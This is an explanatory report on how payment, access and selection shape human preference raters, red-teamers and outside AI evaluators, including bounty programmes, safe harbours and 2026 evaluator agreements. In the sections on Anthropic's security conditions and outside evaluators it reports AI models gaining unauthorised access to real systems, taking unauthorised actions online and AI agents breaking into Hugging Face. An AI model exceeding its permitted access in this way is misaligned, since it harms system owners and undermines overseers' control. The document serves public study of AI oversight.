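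Some projects make raters' future work depend on how often they agree with other raters. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, found that several of its busiest workers were labelling posts without reading them. It then restricted later batches to people who had matched the majority at least half the time over 20 or more labels. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, managers paused and retrained annotators whose agreement fell below a threshold. These academic projects' rules do catch careless work, but neither project tested whether the rules also led conscientious people to change their answers. If a developer used its own reference answers in place of the majority's, the same rules would reward agreement with the developer.

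Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although widespread disagreement often means the task is unclear. Raters who have lost pay this way have an obvious reason to give the expected answer next time, but how often they do so is unknown. Raters also have some power. According to *Brexit Means Brexit*, many people who post work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk hesitate to reject bad submissions because workers might retaliate on review sites.

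Insecure work could also affect ratings in less deliberate ways. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The most direct test they propose would compare raters' choices with how much distressing material each rater had seen, but only developers and vendors have the records this requires.

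### Familiarity with one model's style

Raters who spend months with one model may come to associate its usual length, tone and layout with good answers. InstructGPT's training raters were especially close to the model because it was first trained on example answers they had written. But the held-out raters liked it about as much, which is evidence against a large familiarity effect in that case.

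That test is harder to repeat now because new raters may already use ChatGPT or Claude every day, whereas in 2022 they had probably never used a chatbot like InstructGPT. Raters who have been kept away from the training data may therefore still know the model's style. A current study would at least have to ask raters which chatbots they use and compare the answers with their votes.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

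A rater can also use a model to choose the rating, possibly one made by the developer whose product they are rating. The data would then record the model's output as a human preference.

People readily follow a model's suggestions, even when they are free to reject them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccines, with five annotators for each. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators worked no faster with the suggestions, but were more confident in their answers.

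The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. Meta's Llama gained slightly more, rising from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

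The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were not specialists, so experts on a task with clearer answers might be more resistant. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of machine translation, raters reviewed lists of translation errors to which the researchers had added false entries. On average, the raters removed most of the false entries, but a minority of raters often left them in.

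It is hard to know how many raters use AI without saying so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and the most common warning signs were a characteristic writing style and suspiciously fast completion. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and that 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. These figures may not apply to preference data, because a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no writing to examine.

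Paid comparison work also has the problem of raters using AI, as the Mercor contractors who used it to critique AI had already shown. One annotator hired to compare AI-written research plans for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) was caught using a language model during the pilot. The researchers then added instructions in white text on the white page, which a person would not notice but a chatbot would read if the annotator pasted in the whole task. They also told the annotation service to enforce a ban on language models.

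A chatbot used as a rater has tendencies of its own. Jha tested three open models as judges, and all of them agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. When Jha swapped the order of the answers, the models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs.

### Why hiring more raters may not help

Averaging many ratings reduces error most when raters make different mistakes. Raters who share a vendor, a set of instructions or a favourite chatbot are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

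Suppose each of *n* raters gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and the correlation between any two raters' errors is *r*. The variance of the average score is then:

σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent raters, *r* is zero and the variance is simply σ²/*n*. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average:

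effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Forty raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 40 divided by 8.8, or about 4.5, independent raters. Hiring 400 raises this only to 4.95, and no number of raters can raise it above 1/*r*, which is 5. Recruiting from separate pools helps more if the pools make different mistakes, but correlation within each pool still reduces the equivalent number. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

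The correlations in these examples are assumptions. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured the correlation among the people who produce preference data. Researchers have measured it among AI judges and found it to be high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when their verdict was unanimous. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Human raters who secretly consult the same chatbot could make similarly correlated errors.

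The formula does not capture a bias shared by the whole pool. Suppose every rater's score also includes the same bias, *b*. The expected average is then the true quality plus *b*, however many raters there are. Its expected squared error is σ² divided by the effective number of raters, plus *b*². Adding raters can shrink the first term but does not change *b*².

More votes can make the wrong result look more convincing. For example, users might be evenly split between two models while a pool of raters leans five percentage points towards model A. The table shows the expected result in this case if the votes are otherwise independent.

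| Number of votes | Expected share for model A | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 54% to 56% |

With 100 votes, the interval still includes the true figure of 50%, but with 10,000 it no longer does. Comparing the raters with each other would not reveal the error, because subtracting one rater's score from another's cancels the bias they share.

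Training can magnify a small bias. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points towards a certain kind of answer, which raises the overall preference for that answer from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the data exactly then widens the gap between the scores of the favoured answer and the alternative by about 0.12. In an idealised version of the next training step, this multiplies the main model's odds of giving the favoured answer over the alternative by *e* to the power of 0.12/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The size of the effect in a real system depends on details that developers rarely publish.

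### The effect of being paid by the developer

No study seems to have isolated the effect of being paid by the developer. OpenAI paid both the training raters and the held-out raters for InstructGPT, so comparing the two groups can't show whether its payment affected their ratings. Jha's groups differed in expertise or in their role in building the test, and Ghafouri and colleagues grouped raters by consistency, so neither study isolates the effect of payment.

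Simple favouritism may be limited. In training work, both answers often come from the developer's own models, so the rater has no competitor to mark down. In a comparison between companies, raters can deliberately favour the company that pays them only if they know which company that is and can recognise its model, and many raters do not know who the client is.

Pay could still shift ratings through the other mechanisms. Raters who need the next project can learn from their quality scores which answers the developer prefers, even if they never learn its name. Their ratings would then move towards those preferences without any conscious loyalty to the developer.

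To separate these effects, researchers could give all raters the same answers, instructions and fee, but randomly vary whether they are told the money comes from the developer of one model, its competitor or an organisation with no stake in the result. They could also vary whether the payer controls future work, to distinguish loyalty from fear of losing income. Researchers have run experiments on paid experts in other professions, but apparently not yet on the people who rate AI.

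## Who chooses the red-teamers, and what do they depend on?

Developers choose most of the people who red-team their models. Even red-teamers with their own funding usually need something from the developer, such as early access to a model or an account that stays open. Some of this control is reasonable, particularly when the work involves biological weapons or hacking. But it also lets a developer influence which dangers red-teamers look for and what the public learns about them.

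### Where red-teamers come from

The table shows the usual arrangements for six sources of red-teamers, though individual contracts differ.

| Source | Who selects them | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Invited experts | Developer | Developer, sometimes in credits or prestige | Developer first, then experts can add to it | Mainly the developer |
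| Vendors' contractors | Vendor or developer | Developer, often through the vendor | Developer | Developer |
| Specialist firms | Developer | Usually the developer | Firm and developer together | Firm, often after the developer's review |
| Paid public contests | Entrants volunteer, but private contests screen them | Organiser or developer | Organiser or developer | Depends on the rules |
| Government institutes | Government | Government | Institute, within the access it gets | Institute, except for confidential information |

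Staff red-teamers have the most secure jobs. However, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) warns that they may be unable to refuse an assignment, or to raise concerns publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The essay, by four Microsoft researchers, draws largely on studies of content moderators and other data workers because there is little research on red-teamers.

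Developers invite outside experts to supply knowledge that their staff lack. In 2023 OpenAI advertised for members of a standing red-teaming network. The criteria included relevant expertise, varied backgrounds and "no conflicts of interest", which the advertisement did not define. OpenAI chooses members for each project, pays them for their time and usually requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some might work only five hours in a year. More than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o before its release, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

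Experts may care about more than the fee. Gillespie and colleagues note that developers have rewarded some with prestige, free use of models or job opportunities instead of money. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that early access can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in their research or business.

Contractors have less security. In an early project, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoke a model into behaving badly and then judge how harmful its answers were. The work can be distressing, since red-teamers may have to imagine what a harasser or terrorist would want and then read what the model writes. Content moderators see similar material, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Organisers can let people avoid subjects they find unbearable, but contractors who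 fear losing work may not ask to. Subjects that many people avoid may also get less testing.

Specialist firms bring their own staff and methods. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Cathedral Systems to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure (TechRadar, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*). Such firms may not be free to publish everything they find. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing research from their work. By October 2026, OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new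 ones. New evaluators therefore have less freedom to publish, and they may also have the most need to keep the client satisfied.

Public contests attract people a developer might never think to invite. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested leading models, and the organisers made the event accessible to novices and even children. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a new contest with $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of leading companies' models. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that the organisers of volunteer events have to negotiate access with AI companies, which decide whether to act on the results.

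Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested new models before release. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a senior US official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute's access therefore depended on a foreign government as well as on the two companies.

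### Who decides where to look

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about which risks to test, because they know most about the model and have seen the early results. They then recruit people suited to testing those risks. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The company also decides which version of the model red-teamers see and writes their instructions.

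This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it can leave no one looking for unexpected risks. If a developer recruits 20 chemists and 20 security specialists, all 40 can do excellent work and still miss that the model gives harmful advice to people with eating disorders. Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in social media companies, which at first relied on their own employees to recognise harmful content and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

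Some of OpenAI's red-teamers therefore get open-ended instructions. In such testing of DALL-E 3, they found gaps in its safeguards against misleading images and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used red-teamers' prompts as starting points for automated tests, with GPT-4 generating further examples. This makes the initial choice of red-teamers more important, because if nobody explored a subject, the automated tests will include no prompts about it, and later models may go unchecked on that subject.

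OpenAI also decides what counts as a fault. After a campaign, its staff check whether each troubling answer violates an existing policy and, if no policy applies, decide whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside red-teamers may disagree with the company about what is safe or acceptable.

Even a government institute may rely on the developer to choose which dangers to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the UK institute used harmful requests supplied by OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute found a way past the safeguards that worked across those requests, so using OpenAI's requests did not guarantee a favourable result. But the test could not reveal much about kinds of misuse that the requests did not cover.

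### How pay can affect the findings

No experiment seems to have compared the findings of red-teamers paid in different ways, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the incentives and from what has happened in bounty programmes.

OpenAI says it never makes payment for an outside assessment depend on the result. But red-teamers, like auditors, may still hope for another contract. A red-teamer with an 80% chance of being rehired after each job would get four more jobs on average. If regularly writing severe reports lowered that chance to 60%, the average would fall to one and a half. There could also be an incentive to report more faults, because a safety team that wants to find them has little reason to rehire a red-teamer who never reports any. Which incentive is stronger depends largely on whether the people who choose the next red-teamers are judged on finding problems or on releasing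 the product.

Paying red-teamers per fault rewards them for finding something, but it can favour quantity over severity. In a hypothetical programme, a minor fault pays $500 and takes five hours to find. A serious fault pays $30,000, but each search takes 200 hours and two in three fail. Looking for minor faults therefore earns an average of $100 an hour, compared with $50 for serious ones.

Bounties can also attract reports of faults that do not exist. The open-source software project curl ended its programme in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, some AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Checking such reports takes time that staff could spend on real faults.

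In November 2026 OpenAI raised its bounties for security faults. Researchers can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000 for a critical fault in a core product, and up to $172,000 with bonuses for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A bonus for reliable demonstrations should discourage careless reports. OpenAI also introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. The scheme may keep good researchers interested, but it gives those at the top more to lose if they fall out with the company.

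Bounties direct researchers' attention towards whatever the rules reward. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety problems that fall outside ordinary security. An attack that takes over a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but an attack that succeeds one time in five could still harm many people if millions use the product. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI tests some of these in private campaigns instead.

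One such campaign, on biology, offered $25,000 in April 2026 to the first person to defeat the safeguards on all five of OpenAI's test questions with a single method. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. Smaller awards for partial successes are at OpenAI's discretion, so a red-teamer who has defeated the safeguards on three questions might delay reporting it while trying for the full prize.

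### Vetting for dangerous work

A red-teamer who finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon has found something others could misuse, so developers have good reason to check who does this work and to keep some findings secret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed applications from others. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who thought OpenAI had ignored a serious fault could not say so publicly without breaking the agreement.

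The person who defines a test may also help to find the testers. In an OpenAI job advertisement for a biological red-teaming specialist, the duties include writing questions and success criteria, and identifying outside experts to work with. One person's view of the main dangers could therefore influence both the test and the choice of testers.

An outside organisation can do some of the vetting itself. METR, for example, checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, uses code names for unreleased models and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers. A developer could then approve METR's security practices without approving each employee's opinions.

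A developer that chooses who gets access can exclude critics and cite security, or give no reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Some applicants without connections never heard back. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that the sample is skewed and that companies may simply have had too many applications. But an applicant who gets no answer cannot tell whether the company had security concerns, ran out of time or objected to their previous research.

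Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each would approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a developer could still exclude critics by choosing only friendly intermediaries.

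### Anthropic's security conditions

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external cybersecurity tests. An evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. In August the UK institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full abilities.

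Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It resumed the outside tests with new conditions, set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards should now:

- run the tests in an isolated environment, normally with no internet access, and check the isolation before every evaluation;
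- find out beforehand, under close supervision, whether the model can escape;
- confirm that each task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to break the rules;
- state in every prompt what the model may and may not do;
- monitor the model continuously, alert a person if it goes outside the permitted scope, and end the test.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices. These practices address what went wrong, and none of them limits what an evaluator may conclude. But they give Anthropic some influence over how tests are designed, because an evaluator who needs internet access must work out with the company whether they can detect and stop dangerous behaviour. The UK institute had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Small organisations may also struggle to afford the preparation and monitoring.

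OpenAI models were involved in related incidents at the UK institute and at Irregular, a specialist firm. In August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review its rules for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Irregular had also told other developers about incidents in the same faulty environment. When several developers rely on one firm, a mistake at that firm can interrupt outside testing for all of them.

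### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Some red-teamers work uninvited. They open ordinary accounts, test products already on the market and publish what they find. The developer neither selects nor pays them, but it can close their accounts or sue them.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated its "visual plagiarism problem". Companies could also try to sue testers under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. Some researchers respond by choosing less sensitive subjects or telling only close contacts what they have found. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that testers may worry about their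 chances of a job at the company.

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise good-faith testers two protections. A legal safe harbour would stop the developer from suing them, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension or give them a fair appeal. Testers would still have to respect users' privacy and give the developer time to fix a fault before publishing it, usually 90 days. The developer would no longer be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic both were under their policies at the time.

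Developers have reason to be cautious, because a person seeking help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and publishing a working jailbreak can help criminals before the company has fixed it. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would protect only people who followed the rules, so malicious users could still be punished.

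That argument is strong when applied to tests for bias, false information or copying. It is weaker for tests involving biological weapons, because a model may already have released dangerous information by the time anyone judges the tester's conduct. Approval in advance by an independent body would suit those tests better.

Developers have been slow to offer such protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy may not cover tests for problems such as discrimination or toxic language.

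HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for companies, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if somebody else sues. These promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may therefore need promises from both the shop and the developer of the underlying model.

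## What ties do outside evaluators have to the AI companies they assess?

Some outside evaluators take money from AI companies and others refuse it, but all of them need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. In 2026, this dependence on access caused more open conflict than fees did. Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators to work in their offices, then spent the autumn negotiating what the evaluators could see, whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

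### Fees, donations and conflict policies

METR accepts free tokens from AI companies but no money, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Its supporters include charitable foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

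METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports, as it did with its shared research centre and its staff's close relationships with company employees. NPR reported that METR balances "required skills and potential bias" in applying the policy, so a conflict does not automatically exclude anyone. METR also competes with the developers for staff, and on its *Careers* page it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Good pay gives evaluators less reason to leave for a developer, but it does not affect their existing friendships there.

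Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, takes a different view of fees. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. This rule is stricter than METR's approach, which weighs skills against bias, but it covers only financial interests. Apollo's published rules do not mention friendships or former jobs.

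Apollo still needs customers, and only a few companies develop the most advanced models. It has also done joint research with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encouraged similar behaviour. Financial auditors would call this a possible self-review threat, because people may be reluctant to find fault with methods they helped develop or study. However, Apollo's role in the earlier research was to stress-test OpenAI's methods, which could equally have made it more sceptical. The research also gave Apollo knowledge that a newcomer would lack.

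OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credits for using its models, and that some decline. Evaluators of the same model can therefore have different financial ties to its developer, and readers depend on the evaluators' disclosures to learn which ones accepted.

Government institutes do not need fees from developers, but they have ties to other evaluators. The UK institute donates to METR and works with it, and METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If METR and the UK institute reached the same verdict on a model, their agreement would be less independent than agreement between two unconnected organisations.

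### Dependence on access

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

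A shortage of time can make a report more favourable even if nobody asks for a favourable verdict. If evaluators have a 10% chance each day of finding a particular fault, they have an 88% chance of finding it within 20 days but only a 34% chance within four. An evaluator who objects to the schedule can refuse the work, but then the public gets no outside report. SecureBio accepted the short test and disclosed how much time it had lacked.

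Access also affects how evaluators write. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, to investigate. METR took no payment. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they also could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data.

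OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that the report had lost nothing else important to its conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they added that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

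A developer that expects harsh treatment may keep outsiders away after its next accident, and the public would then learn less. METR and Redwood's worry therefore concerned the public's interest as well as their own. But such caution can benefit the company under review just as favouritism would. Because it does not depend on a fee, a shareholding or a friendship, the usual conflict-of-interest rules would not remove it. Readers know about it only because METR and Redwood chose to disclose it, and they cannot tell how different the report would otherwise have been.

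METR's control over its own text has varied between projects. METR says the companies covered in its May 2026 report on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. In a later review of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Tom's Guide reported that METR was also unpaid for this review.

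Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### The September pledges and Accenture

The Hugging Face incident made outside evaluation a public issue. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

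Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was to lead the work, which included red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. It said it would pay for Accenture's contribution directly because the work was important and urgent, but that pooled or government funds should pay in the long term.

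Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 to help large companies adopt its AI, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). This partnership gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to look safe, although its knowledge of how businesses use AI may well be an advantage for the evaluation, as Anthropic says. If Faculty reported a serious danger, Accenture's consultants might have to explain it to clients they had encouraged to use Claude. For a firm of Accenture's size, that could matter more than the evaluation fee.

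OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, though it did not name its embedded evaluators until November. It wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing began. Under the principles, evaluators would control their findings, and the company could protect sensitive information. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, such as its failure to act on a warning.

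At the end of September, leading AI executives signed a one-page accord at the White House. It included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but contained no rules on how to conduct the evaluations.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators had also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture could not have met that condition without giving up much of its work with Anthropic.

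### The October dispute over publication

The September pledges did not settle who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

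The companies feared that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Anthropic also argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to safety, and that details of its computing power and training were commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see this information in confidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

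A trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. Evaluators who want to know whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people may have to examine the rewards, which a competitor would also like to see. If the developer redacts that evidence, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

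One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Both could reduce leaks, but an observer might discourage staff from speaking frankly. The ban would also be hard on a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and works with several developers.

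METR separates people within the organisation by limiting their access to confidential information. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information kept within a restricted internal group. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can challenge the team's reasoning before publication.

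CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because the details are confidential. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is widespread, evaluators could lose some of their best sources, even at a company that grants them generous access.

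### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

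METR still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worried that the architecture could leak because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share such details when the stakes justified it. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it could require redactions in narrow categories the two sides had defined beforehand. METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

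These terms gave METR much more freedom than the strict editorial control that, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic had still been seeking on 5 October. They did not apply to everyone, however. Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
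- The third tier adds access close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in it.

SecureBio was in the first tier when it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards. Newer partners start with less freedom so that Anthropic can check their competence and ability to keep secrets, which is a reasonable precaution. But the arrangement gives SecureBio reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic, because it needs approval for the current report and Anthropic will decide whether it moves up a tier.

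Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners or decide what they may inspect, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic pointed out that this requirement is in tension with Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture.

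### OpenAI's November contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of the work, conversations with employees, publication, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators could see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

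Apollo Research described its terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These terms can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers technically infeasible or too risky to share, or that it wants to protect as intellectual property |
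| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the employees, but Apollo can suggest others |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Right to object | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how limits and redactions affect its conclusions |

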